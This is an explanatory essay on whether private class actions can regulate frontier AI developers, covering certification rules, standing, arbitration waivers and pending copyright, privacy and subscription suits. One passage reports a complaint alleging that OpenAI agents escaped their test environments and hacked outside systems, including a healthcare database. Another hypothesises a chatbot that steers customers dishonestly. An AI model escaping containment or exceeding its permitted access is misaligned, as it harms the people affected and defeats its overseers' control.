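# Can Private Class Actions Govern Frontier AI Developers?

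## How a class action works and what it would mean for one to govern a company

A class action is a lawsuit in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of a larger group. Most members never appear in court, and some do not know they have a claim. The result binds every member, win or lose, except those who opt out in time where the rules allow it. Class actions have roots in early English law. In U.S. federal courts, Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which dates from 1937, governs them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Lawsuits* (2024), the rule took its modern form in 1966, when amendments allowed classes to sue for money and gave each member a right to opt out.

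Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They now face many private lawsuits. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Master list of lawsuits v. AI* (2024) included 90 suits by March 10, 2026, though it also covers smaller firms and counts cases separately even after a court has joined them. There is comparatively little binding safety law. In September 2026 the heads of several of these companies endorsed a slower pace of development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). This raises the question of whether private suits can do some of what legislation has not. One ordinary case shows why the size of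 the settlements is a poor guide to the answer.

### One suit from complaint to payment

Google Assistant is voice-activated software that is supposed to respond when someone says "Hey Google". In 2019 users sued Google in federal court in California, alleging that the assistant also recorded private conversations without that cue and that Google used the recordings to target advertising, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). A class action like this one begins with a complaint, in which the named plaintiffs set out their allegations and ask to represent everyone in the same position. The class is only proposed until a judge grants that request.

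A defendant usually starts by filing a motion to dismiss, arguing that the law would give the plaintiffs no remedy even if everything they allege were true. Judges often dismiss some claims and keep others. In November 2026, a judge dismissed part of a proposed class action over how much usage Anthropic had advertised for its top-tier Claude subscriptions, but found the advertising "plausibly misleading" (Law360, *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*). When claims survive the motion, the plaintiffs still have to prove their facts, but the case can move to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

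Next comes certification, the court's decision that the case may proceed for the whole class. The text of Rule 23 in the U.S. Code's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2021) sets four conditions for every class:

- The members are too numerous to join the suit one by one. Courts generally accept more than 40.
- They share at least one question of law or fact.
- The named plaintiffs' claims are typical of the rest.
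- The named plaintiffs will protect the other members' interests fairly and adequately.

A class seeking money must usually also show predominance, which means that the questions its members share outweigh the questions particular to each member, and that a class action is better than other ways of resolving the dispute. Predominance is a serious obstacle for many AI harms because each user's conversation with a chatbot is different. A class seeking an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, can avoid the predominance requirement if the defendant treated the whole class alike. Members of an injunction class have no automatic right to opt out.

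Most class actions settle. By May 2025 Google was close to a deal with a class that Law360's *In re Google Assistant Privacy Litigation* described as "30 million-strong," and in January 2026 the two sides filed a $68 million settlement. In a settlement the class gives up claims, which are listed in a part of the agreement called the release. Rule 23 requires a judge to approve the deal because absent members would give up rights they never discussed with a lawyer. Judge Beth Labson Freeman granted preliminary approval in March and scheduled the final hearing for October 1, 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Google Assistant $68 Million Privacy Settlement Gets First Nod* (2026).

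Between those two dates, members received notice and could file a claim for a share of the money, opt out and keep the right to sue alone, or stay in and object to the terms. Open Class Actions, a website that tracks settlements, listed August 27 as the deadline for all three. A member who did nothing would get no payment and, once the judge approved the deal, would still lose the released claims.

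At the final hearing, the judge may approve a settlement only if it is "fair, reasonable, and adequate". Under Rule 23, the judge must consider how well the lawyers represented the class, whether the two sides bargained at arm's length, the costs and risks of a trial, how the money will reach class members, and how much the lawyers will be paid. Nobody may pay an objector to withdraw unless the court approves, which makes it harder to object just to get such a payment.

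Split evenly among 30 million people, the $68 million Google settlement comes to $2.27 each. The lawyers may ask for up to a third of it, about $22.7 million, according to LexisNexis' *Google settles Google Assistant privacy lawsuit for $68 million*. The administrator nevertheless estimates payments of $32 to $80 per device, according to Levine (2026) in *Google Assistant $68M Settlement*. Payments that large are possible only if few members file claims, because the roughly $45 million left after a one-third fee would cover about 1.4 million devices at $32 each. None of these figures measures whether Google Assistant now records fewer people by mistake.

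### Why lawyers bring cases that no victim would

The classic illustration is *Carnegie v. Household International*, which a federal appeals court in Chicago decided in 2004. The plaintiffs sued a bank and several tax preparers over loans made against expected tax refunds. According to Feldman's *Carnegie v. Household International, Inc*, they sued on behalf of 17 million borrowers, each of whom sought $15 to $30. Judge Richard Posner observed that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30." The legal scholar Klerman quotes the line to explain Posner's economic case for class actions, which is that if nobody can afford to sue over a small loss, a company can inflict that loss on millions of people and pay for none of it.

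Under a contingency fee, the lawyers advance the costs of the case, take a share of the money if they win and get nothing if they lose. A third of a $30 claim would pay for only a few minutes of a lawyer's time, but the 17 million claims together come to between $255 million and $510 million. A settlement for a tenth of the lower figure would yield a fee of $8.5 million at the same rate, enough to justify years of work and the expense of expert witnesses. Posner explained in a 2014 opinion that class actions matter most where each claim is too small to pay for its own suit. In AI cases, even fairly large claims may be too small, because showing what went wrong inside a model can take costly testing. A claim worth $50,000 is not worth bringing alone if the experts cost $100,000.

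The drawback is that the clients barely supervise their lawyers. Someone with $30 at stake will not read the filings, and the Congressional Research Service notes that courts have warned of lawyers who put their fee ahead of relief for the class when negotiating. It also reports the worry that a defendant facing ruinous total liability will settle even a weak case. Johnston (2017), in *High Cost, Little Compensation, No Harm to Deter*, examined class actions under federal consumer protection statutes in the Northern District of Illinois and found that the lawyers' fees often exceeded everything the class received. Judges sometimes push back. According to Eslinger (2026), in *Google $700M Deal Nears Approval As Judge Questions Fees*, a judge reviewing a $700 million antitrust deal between Google, state governments and consumers called the 100,000 hours claimed by the consumers' lawyers "grotesquely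 bloated", though he still expected to approve the deal.

How much Johnston's finding matters depends on what class actions are for. A suit that pays its lawyers more than its clients is a poor way to compensate people, but it might still discourage misconduct, since the defendant loses the same amount whoever receives it. Johnston argues that in many of these cases there may have been no harm to deter. The rules may also change. The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules (2025), which considers changes to the federal rules, had several Rule 23 questions on its October 2025 agenda, including extra payments to named plaintiffs and the approval of settlements reached before certification.

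### Other suits on behalf of many people

News reports often fail to distinguish class actions from other kinds of lawsuit, such as mass torts. A mass tort is a large set of individual injury suits over one product. A single judge often coordinates the suits without merging them into a class, and each plaintiff keeps a separate claim that is large enough to be worth pursuing. In February 2026, California coordinated roughly a dozen suits this way as *In re ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2026).

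State attorneys general can also sue, and they don't need class certification or an injured client. Florida's attorney general filed an enforcement action against OpenAI on June 1, 2026, on grounds of safety and deceptive trade practices. An attorney general can seek fines and corrective measures, but can also drop a case for policy or political reasons.

Advocacy groups can also sue. On November 12, 2026, four of them sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a California state court (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They want an order halting further development of new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The groups are suing in their own names, with no class to certify and no settlement fund to divide. A lawyer paid a share of the recovery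 would have little reason to take such a case.

### When a suit governs a developer

Solow-Niederman (2024) argues in *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* that American courts are already regulating AI through private suits, and that it is a mistake not to call this regulation. Judges decide which AI injuries count and who may seek redress for them. Lawsuits can also reveal facts about private systems and put problems on the public agenda while legislatures are deadlocked. But Solow-Niederman warns that unusual facts can produce bad general rules, that a few courts hear most of the cases, and that harms to the public as a whole may go without a remedy.

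*Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a 2025 paper by Goldberg and Hansen for the Progressive Policy Institute, argues that private lawyers who can make money by enforcing a rule will pursue the most profitable violations. These are often technical violations that hurt nobody. The paper's best example is the federal law on unsolicited calls and texts, which lets plaintiffs recover up to $1,500 per message without proving a loss. Plaintiffs filed 2,788 cases under it in 2024, 67% more than the year before. An attorney general who finds that a developer was not complicit in a user's wrongdoing can give it a chance to correct the model, but a lawyer working for a share of the penalties has little reason to do so.

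These positions conflict less than they seem to. Goldberg and Hansen object to new private rights of action for AI, which are legal provisions that let private people, not only officials, sue over a violation, but they accept that injured people should be able to sue for compensation. Their figures show that lawyers file many cases but don't measure whether companies now send fewer unwanted texts. Lawsuits can make products safer even when the lawyers who bring them are greedy. Solow-Niederman uses "regulation" for any constraining effect, intended or not, so a ruling that pushed companies toward more dangerous behavior would count.

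A class action governs a developer if it changes what the developer builds, releases or monitors in a way that reduces harm and would not have happened anyway. The last condition is the hardest to check, because a company under suit usually faces pressure from reporters, regulators and customers as well, and a fix made a month after a complaint may have been under development for a year. Suits can influence companies in two ways. Specific deterrence is the effect of a suit on the later conduct of the company that was sued. General deterrence is the effect of the threat of suits on companies that have not yet been sued. It is harder to detect, because the best evidence for it would be a product that was never released.

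A class action can have four outcomes for the company that was sued. One is changed conduct, as when the developer retrains a model, withholds a feature or starts watching for a kind of misuse it used to ignore. Another is changed paperwork, typically boilerplate consent, meaning standard terms or click-through notices that make a practice lawful without altering it. Some settlements fall between the two. In March 2026 a judge approved a settlement that requires Google to let account holders keep their personal data out of the auctions for targeted advertising, and to maintain that option for three years. It covers more than 169 million users, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's Real Time Ad Bidding Settlement Gets Final Court Nod* (2026). The settlement makes a real change for people who find the setting and use it, but is little more than paperwork for everyone else. The plaintiffs valued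 it at anywhere from $1.4 billion to $21.6 billion, a range too wide to be much help in estimating how many people would be in each group.

The third outcome is that the company pays but doesn't change its behavior. A settlement fund like the one in the Google Assistant case is an example, unless other evidence shows that the product behaves differently. The payment may still deter other companies.

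A class action could also change companies' conduct for the worse. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They alleged that the companies' leaders had illegally agreed to slow AI development, which made paid subscriptions less valuable. According to Fortune, their lead lawyer also warned about safety, saying that AI could kill everyone if private deals between profit-seeking companies control its safety, and the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for rules or an antitrust exemption. But if the suit deterred developers from agreeing on precautions while no such rules or exemption existed, it would change the conduct of the most important companies in the field and leave people less safe.

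## Which AI harms can be litigated as a class

A class action can change what a developer does only if a judge agrees that the members' claims belong together. That is easier to show when a single bad decision by the developer injures everyone in the same way, as it can when hundreds of millions of people use one model. But the model gives each of them a different answer, which makes their claims harder to combine. Whether a class is possible depends largely on whether the plaintiffs have to prove what the developer did or what happened in each conversation.

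### One model, many different answers

Commonality requires class members to share a question of law or fact. The Supreme Court made this rule stricter in 2011 in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, a suit on behalf of about 1.5 million women that accused the retailer of paying and promoting them less than men. The majority held that a shared question counts only if one answer to it would settle an issue central to every member's claim. It found no such question because Wal-Mart had left most pay and promotion decisions to local managers, who might each have had different reasons.

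If Wal-Mart had instead scored every employee with a single algorithm, experts could have tested it for bias once, and the result would have been relevant to all 1.5 million claims. The litigation over RealPage, which sells software that recommends rents to landlords, is similar. Tenants allege that landlords who used to set rents separately began using one system to set them, and so in effect fixed prices together. The defendants reply that each landlord was free to reject the software's recommendations. If that's right, the tenants have the same problem as the women in *Wal-Mart*, because they are challenging many separate decisions with nothing to tie them together.

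AI can also replace a printed brochure, which makes every customer the same promise, with a chatbot that answers each customer differently. Developers add some randomness on purpose, so even two people who type the same words can get different replies. A court may have to read the transcripts one by one if a claim depends on those replies, but the variation may not matter if the claim depends on how the developer trained the model.

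AI may also change how a class proves its case. If an employer screens job applicants with a biased model, experts could rerun every application through a corrected model and list the people who should have reached an interview, which nobody could do with thousands of human recruiters. However, two unbiased models can treat a group equally well and still disagree about a particular applicant, so the list might not show whom the bias hurt. Judges have also been wary of replacing individual proof with statistics, which Justice Antonin Scalia called "Trial by Formula" in *Wal-Mart*. But in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the Court let workers at a pork plant use average times to prove unpaid hours, because each worker could have used the same evidence in an individual suit.

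A class in federal court must also have standing, which requires a concrete injury. The leading case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. It had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to businesses, and the Supreme Court held that only those 1,853 could recover damages for the false alerts. The other 6,332 had errors only in TransUnion's internal files, which the Court compared to a defamatory letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. They also argued that TransUnion might have sent out their reports later, but the Court held that a risk of harm that never occurred does not by itself justify damages. A risk of future harm may justify an injunction if the harm is imminent and substantial enough.

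### Five harms and their prospects

Copying books to train a model is a good candidate for a class action because the developer does the copying before anyone uses the model. Predominance decides these cases, and it depends heavily on what records exist. In July 2025 Judge William Alsup certified a class of authors whose books Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries (JURIST, *US federal judge certifies class action against Anthropic over AI training piracy*, 2025). He refused to certify a class where the files and their metadata were too thin to show readily whether the books were under copyright (Donoho, *Gen AI Class Action Key Decisions And Trends In 2025*, 2025). The court would have had to investigate those books individually.

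Authors and artists suing Google have had a harder time. Judge Eumi Lee struck their original class definition as "fail-safe", meaning people belonged to the class only if they had a winning claim. If Google won, the class would have no members, so the result would bind nobody. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee strikes fail safe class allegations v Google in AI lawsuit* (2025) quotes a workable definition, which covers anyone in the United States who owned a U.S. copyright in a work that Google used for training.

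That fixed the class definition but not the predominance problem, because Google already holds licenses for much of the content on its platforms. At a hearing in February 2026, Judge Lee considered whether potentially thousands of authors and artists could be sorted into classes at all (Bloomberg Law, *Google's Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit*, 2026). The plaintiffs answered that the whole case rests on one claim, that Google systematically copied millions of works without permission (Miller, *Google licensing deals complicate certification of US AI-training case*, 2026). Judge Lee paused discovery until she rules (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *In re Google Generative AI Litigation*). She had not ruled by October 19, when Google was arguing that ownership, licensing and damages must all be proved work by work (PayAuthors, *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead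 counsel oppose textbook authors' bid*, 2026).

Copyright claims over what a model produces are much worse candidates for class treatment. In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss authors' claims that ChatGPT's output infringes their books. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) reports that he reproduced several ChatGPT summaries of George R. R. Martin's works and concluded that they conveyed the "overall tone and feel" of the originals. Deciding the same question for a whole class would require repeating that comparison for every book.

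Users could sue as a class over the use of their private chats if the same thing happened to everyone's data. Saje Lim, for example, alleges that OpenAI disclosed users' queries to Meta and Google by building both companies' technology into its website's code (Top Class Actions, 2026). If the code did this for all users, inspecting it once would resolve much of every user's claim.

Two other ChatGPT users allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). That class would be harder to maintain because many users' chats may never have reached a reviewer, much as the reports of 6,332 people in *TransUnion* were not sent to third parties. Standing is therefore likely to determine how large a privacy class can be, although a court may dismiss a vague complaint first. A judge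 dismissed a proposed class action over Gemini's alleged tracking of private emails, chats and video calls, with permission to amend, because the plaintiffs had not specified what data Google accessed or what future harm they faced (Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*).

Missing records can defeat privacy classes as well. On August 27, 2026, a federal judge denied certification in a suit over tracking cookies that Google allegedly placed on people's browsers in 2011. The case had been pending for more than 14 years, according to Google's law firm, Mayer Brown (2026). The plaintiffs hadn't shown that encryption keys Google had destroyed would have reliably identified class members (Law360's *Google Beats Cert. Bid Over User Tracking In Safari Browser*). A chatbot company with named accounts and stored transcripts would find it harder to argue that nobody can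 identify its users. But the book cases and the cookie case both give companies an incentive to keep poor records, since doing so may make them harder to sue as a class.

Of the five harms, a misdescribed subscription fits the class action best. Subscribers who saw the same advertisement and paid the same price have a concrete injury, the money they overpaid. The test under California's consumer laws is generally whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer, so the court doesn't have to examine what each buyer believed. The suit over how much usage Anthropic advertised for its top Claude plans has this form. Predominance could still be a problem if the plaintiffs choose the wrong theory of damages. A claim for lost usage would vary from person to person, because some subscribers hit their usage limits every week and others never did. The plaintiffs could avoid that variation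 by claiming instead that everybody paid too much for the advertised allowance. The Supreme Court held in *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013) that the method of calculating damages must match the theory of harm.

Courts are unlikely to certify a damages class of users whom a chatbot encouraged to harm themselves, although these injuries are the most serious of the five. The obstacle is predominance, because causation would have to be proved separately for each user. The class action lawyer Dov Grunschlag, interviewed by the psychiatrist Frances (2025) in *Can a Class Action Lawsuit Force Big AI to Make Chatbots Safer?*, predicted that companies would argue that the conversations, their results and the users' mental health all vary. This argument is strong because a jury would need to know what each person typed over several months, what the chatbot replied, and what else was going on in that person's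 life.

Frances nevertheless argues that a class action may be the only way to get safer chatbots, and cites tobacco as an industry that a class action tamed. The history of tobacco litigation mostly points the other way. In *Castano v. American Tobacco* (1996), a federal appeals court threw out a nationwide class of nicotine-dependent smokers, in part because of individual questions and differences between state laws. State attorneys general, rather than a private class, obtained the 1998 settlement that restricted cigarette advertising. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the wrongful-death and other injury suits against OpenAI have likewise proceeded as individual claims.

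An injunction class is more plausible. If a developer released the same model to everyone without a particular safeguard, users could ask a court to order it for all of them without having to show predominance. They would still need to show that they personally face a real risk of future harm, which is difficult for someone who has stopped using the product.

The last of the five harms is a security breach caused by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. Ordinary breaches lead to class complaints quickly. On December 1, 2025, a California resident sued OpenAI and Mixpanel over a November breach in which hackers obtained names, email addresses and locations (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025)). A class would be no harder to certify if an agent caused the breach, because there would still be one intrusion and one question about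 whether the developer took enough care. The result would again depend on standing. If nobody misuses or publishes the data, many people in the database may have only a risk of future harm. Their one advantage over subscribers is that many would never have accepted the developer's terms of service, so they couldn't have given up the right to sue as a group.

### Class suits pending in late 2026

Copyright suits dominate the litigation. *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) counted 139 U.S. copyright suits against AI companies by August 31. Plaintiffs filed eight more in November (Harfield, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, 2026). Many of these suits are not class actions, and some target smaller firms. The table covers the main proposed and certified class actions against frontier developers and a related suit against Microsoft.

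| Type of claim | Suit | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Copying for training | Authors v. Anthropic | Class certified in part in July 2025, then settled |
| | Authors and artists v. Google | Certification argued, no ruling by October 19, 2026 |
| | Authors v. OpenAI and Microsoft | Fair use before the judge |
| | Thirteen authors v. Meta | Authors seeking to appeal a fair use ruling |
| | Publishers v. Google | Complaint, July 2026 |
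| | Textbook authors v. Meta | Dispute over who should lead the class |
| | 3D artist v. Meta | Dismissed with permission to amend |
| Private data | Google users, over Gemini | Dismissed with permission to amend |
| | ChatGPT users, over contractors' reviews | Complaint |
| | ChatGPT users, over sharing with Meta and Google | Complaint, May 2026 |
| | Children, over OpenAI's data collection | Complaint, October 2026 |
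| Subscriptions | Claude subscribers v. Anthropic | Some claims survived a motion to dismiss |
| Competition | AI subscribers v. four developers | No class certified by October 3, 2026 |
| | ChatGPT users v. Microsoft | Antitrust claim dismissed, other claims continue |
| Data breach | OpenAI user v. OpenAI and Mixpanel | Complaint, December 2025 |

Of these suits, only the one against Anthropic has a certified class. It settled for $1.5 billion, with final court approval (Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*). The journalist John Carreyrou and several other authors opted out of the class to sue six AI companies together (Authors Alliance's *AI class action litigation update*, 2026). A judge later sided with the companies and split a joint suit by Carreyrou and other writers into separate ones (Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright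 Suit Split*).

In the OpenAI litigation, both sides asked Judge Stein in September to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted works is fair use (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026). Briefing was complete by late November, but the court had not yet scheduled a hearing (Authors Guild, *Fair Use Goes to the Judge*, 2026). A judge has already ruled for Meta on the same question, and the authors who sued have asked for permission to appeal (Law360, *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*). That ruling bound only the 13 plaintiffs because the judge had not certified a class. Every other author whose books Meta used can still bring the same claim, so winning on the merits before a class is certified gives a developer limited protection.

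The newer training suits are far from certification. Publishers allege that Google trained Gemini on works they had supplied to Google Books, Play Books and Scholar (Southern, 2026, *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini*). Textbook authors suing Meta want their own lawyers to lead their class. A group of publishers with a separate suit against Meta opposes this as premature (PayAuthors, 2026, *Publishers suing Meta oppose textbook authors' bid*). A 3D artist who accuses Meta of stripping copyright information from art used in training must rewrite the complaint (Law360, *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*).

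Standing has been a problem for publishers too. On December 4, the Second Circuit vacated a ruling that two publishers lacked standing to sue OpenAI, and it sent the case back to the lower court (McDermott, 2026, *Second Circuit Gives Publishers Second Chance in Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*).

The two remaining suits are about competition. One is an antitrust suit over an alleged AI slowdown, in which no judge had certified a class by early October (Levine (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). In the other, ChatGPT users allege that Microsoft undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud computing. Microsoft persuaded the judge to dismiss their antitrust claim but could not force their other claims into private arbitration (Law360, *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*).

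### What the pending suits leave out

None of the class suits in the table is about models that deceive their operators, escape human control or help people build weapons, which are harms that safety researchers worry about. The legal scholars Nguyen and Porter argue that class actions have "stepped into the breach" because Congress and regulators cannot keep up with AI, but they are writing about "input" claims, which concern the works a company copies to train its systems. A developer that lost every one of these cases and licensed all its data could still release a dangerous model.

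Few of the loss-of-control incidents of 2026 would give a class much to sue over. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups alleged in a November complaint that hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped their test environments in July and hacked an outside platform, and that OpenAI didn't notice for days. The complaint also describes agents that tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. A failed hack injures almost nobody, and a false tip to the Philadelphia police, another of the incidents, wasted one department's time. The healthcare database is the most likely exception, if patients could show that someone misused or disclosed their records.

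This largely follows from *TransUnion*. A developer that cuts its safety testing in half exposes everyone to a greater risk, but no one can collect damages for that risk in federal court unless it materializes. Public officials have more freedom to sue. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, and Iowa's included a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents, as Bernard and Hendrix report.

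Class lawyers could address safety by adapting the states' main theory, that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products are safe. Subscribers could make a similar accusation and seek a refund of whatever part of the price reflected the promised safety. A judge might well certify the class, since everyone would have seen roughly the same promises. But the refund would depend on what safety was worth to subscribers paying $20 or $200 a month, and the people most at risk from an escaped agent may not be subscribers.

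### Two changes to the law that would make classes easier

Lawmakers could shift liability from the person or business that used a model to the developer that trained it. Suppose thousands of fraudsters use the same voice-cloning tool. Each fraud is different, and most of the culprits are impossible to find. But every victim's claim against the developer would raise the same question of whether it should have restricted the tool. The Federal Trade Commission has sought comment on a similar rule, which would cover companies that know or have reason to know that others will use their products to impersonate businesses or government officials.

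Certification can be harder without such a rule, as a case outside AI shows. Artists accuse Meta of letting third parties use their works in advertisements. Law360's *Meta Nears Beating Cert. Bid By Artist Suing Over IP In Ads* reports that a judge indicated she was inclined to deny certification because she doubted commonality and typicality. With many different advertisers doing the copying, it's hard to find one decision that wronged every artist.

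Upstream liability would make the developer pay for other people's choices, and a hospital or bank that deploys a model carelessly would have less reason to improve if the developer covered the damage. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot see how people use the model, so it might withhold them from everyone, including users who would have done no harm. Upstream liability also helps a class only if private people may sue. Colorado's 2024 AI law required developers of certain systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but only the state's attorney general could enforce it.

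The other change would relax the requirement that each class member prove causation. A legislature can make it illegal to use a certain kind of system, whatever its effect on a particular person. In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant alleged that the pharmacy chain's AI-scored video interview amounted to a lie detector test, which Massachusetts employers may not require. On that theory, CVS would be liable to every applicant who took the interview, whether or not they should have got the job. Legislators could similarly prohibit companies from offering companion chatbots to children without an age check, and set a fixed penalty for each child.

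But penalties without proof of loss produced the boom in suits over unwanted texts, which Goldberg and Hansen criticize, and the total penalties can far exceed the harm. *TransUnion* also limits such suits in federal court, because a legislature cannot create a concrete injury just by declaring one. State courts may hear them if their own standing rules are looser.

A more proportionate option is to calculate the total harm to the group and divide the damages among its members. Suppose a company's chatbot steers 12,000 customers to an expensive plan when an honest one would have steered 10,000 there, and the wrong plan costs each customer $600. The company has cheated 2,000 people out of $1.2 million, but because the chatbot's replies are partly random, no one can tell which 2,000. A court could order the company to pay $1.2 million and give each of the 12,000 customers $100. The company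 would then pay for exactly the harm it caused, as deterrence requires, but the money would be poorly distributed. The 10,000 customers who were not harmed would receive most of it, and the 2,000 victims would recover only a sixth of their loss. American courts have mostly been unwilling to adopt this approach on their own in toxic exposure cases, where scientists can often estimate how many cancers a chemical caused but not which ones.

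In some disputes over training data, perhaps no single member of the group has a claim. Removing one obscure novel from a model's training data would not change the developer's profits, so its author could not show that any profit came from the book. Yet without a million such novels, the developer might have nothing worth selling. U.S. law has no general rule that lets a class hold a claim that none of its members holds alone. A legislature could create one, or judges might stretch the law of unjust enrichment, which lets a court take away wrongly gained profits.

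## Contracts and statutes that decide whether people may sue together

Users whose claims would meet every requirement for certification may still have given up the right to sue together when they opened an account, by agreeing to a contract term called a class waiver. Companies usually pair this waiver with an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a judge and jury. The hearing is normally private, and courts can overturn the result only on narrow grounds. With both terms in place, each customer must bring a separate claim.

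### Why courts enforce class waivers

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes arbitration agreements enforceable except on grounds that would invalidate any contract, such as fraud or extreme unfairness. California's courts used that exception to strike down class waivers in standard consumer contracts when each customer had little money at stake. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple brought a class action over $30.22 in sales tax on a phone that AT&T advertised as free. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Act overrode California's rule, because class procedures would make arbitration slower, more formal and riskier for defendants. The majority added that AT&T's clause was generous to individuals because it promised at least $7,500 to any customer who won more than the company's last offer. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, quoted Posner's line about suing for $30.

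*American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013) extended this to larger claims. Merchants accused American Express of using its market power to charge them excessive fees. They needed an economic study that would have cost at least several hundred thousand dollars, but no merchant could recover more than $38,549. The Court enforced the waiver anyway. It reasoned that federal law gives people the right to pursue a claim but does not guarantee that the claim will be worth the cost of proving it. A user who needs experts to test a model could easily be in the same position.

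### What users of each company have agreed to

The leading developers' terms differ on arbitration and class suits. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) include both mandatory arbitration and a class waiver. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) include neither. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which cover the Grok chatbot that SpaceX acquired with xAI, bar class suits but send most disputes to court.

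Meta is harder to classify. It requires arbitration for certain disputes over its hardware, and for its smart-glasses app under Meta's *AI Glasses Legal*. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors company terms, reports in *AI Products Subject To Meta AI Terms* that US consumers' disputes under Meta's general terms go to California courts. But users of Meta's AI products must also accept separate Meta AI Terms, so the general terms may not determine whether disputes over its chatbot go to court or arbitration.

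| Terms | Arbitration required | Class suits barred | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, with exceptions such as small claims | Yes | From arbitration, within 30 days |
| SpaceXSI | Only if a court won't enforce the choice of Texas courts | Yes, in any forum | None |
| Anthropic | No, San Francisco courts | No | Not needed |
| Google | No, Santa Clara County courts | No | Not needed |
| Meta (smart-glasses app) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

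These differences help explain which suits exist. In June 2026, Claude subscribers filed their proposed class action over usage limits on plans costing $100 and $200 a month, according to Hoodline's *SF AI Darling Anthropic Slammed With Class Action Over 'Max' Hype* (2026). They could file it in federal court because Anthropic's consumer terms didn't prevent it. ChatGPT subscribers with an identical complaint would have to arbitrate individually unless they had opted out in time. Even if they had opted out, OpenAI could argue that the class waiver still applies, because the opt-out mentions only arbitration.

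The waiver in OpenAI's clause does not prevent either side from joining a class-wide settlement, so OpenAI can block a class action while it is fighting the claims and later use a class settlement to obtain a release from everyone. Users can still ask a court for a "public" injunction, one that protects people in general, but only after they finish arbitrating their own claims. California's Supreme Court held in 2017 that a contract cannot take away the right to seek such an order. In theory, a single user could get a judge to order OpenAI to change the product for everyone, without certifying a class.

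SpaceXSI's terms are more restrictive. If a dispute reaches arbitration, the arbitrator cannot grant an injunction or combine claims, and neither side may disclose the case without the other's consent unless the law requires it. Users must bring federal claims within a year of the events. But the class waiver may be easier to challenge than OpenAI's, because it also applies in court, where the Federal Arbitration Act doesn't protect it. By June 2026, a Grok user named Skaggs had brought a proposed class action that could raise the issue. Top Class Actions (2026) reports that Skaggs accuses the company of sharing users' queries with Google, Meta and TikTok.

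OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI also cap what they owe a user. The cap is generally $100 or the user's recent payments, whichever is greater, though Google's minimum is $200. Courts won't enforce such caps against every kind of claim, but when a cap is enforced, a person who uses ChatGPT for free can recover at most $100.

### Who is not bound

A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, and ChatGPT users may not all have agreed to its terms. In *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that courts look for notice of the terms and some act that shows agreement. Courts readily enforce terms when a user has to click "I agree", but rarely when a company just links to them at the bottom of a page. ChatGPT's homepage tells visitors that they accept the terms by sending a message, but the firm argues that someone could type a question and send it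 without noticing.

A lot of money may depend on this. In a May 2026 complaint over the alleged sharing of ChatGPT queries, the plaintiff estimates that the class has millions of members and relies partly on a California law that provides statutory damages of $5,000 per violation, which a company owes without proof of the actual loss. One violation for each of a million people would come to $5 billion. If the terms are enforceable, the same dispute becomes a series of private arbitrations.

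*Authors File Class Action Lawsuit Over Anthropic's Allegedly Illegal Use*, an article on ClassAction.org, describes a suit over what Anthropic did with the plaintiffs' books, so it made no difference whether they had ever used Claude. The terms also don't bind bystanders, such as a woman whose photograph a stranger uploads to make a fake nude image, or a hospital that an AI agent hacks. This is one reason copyright owners, rather than users, have brought so many of the class actions against developers.

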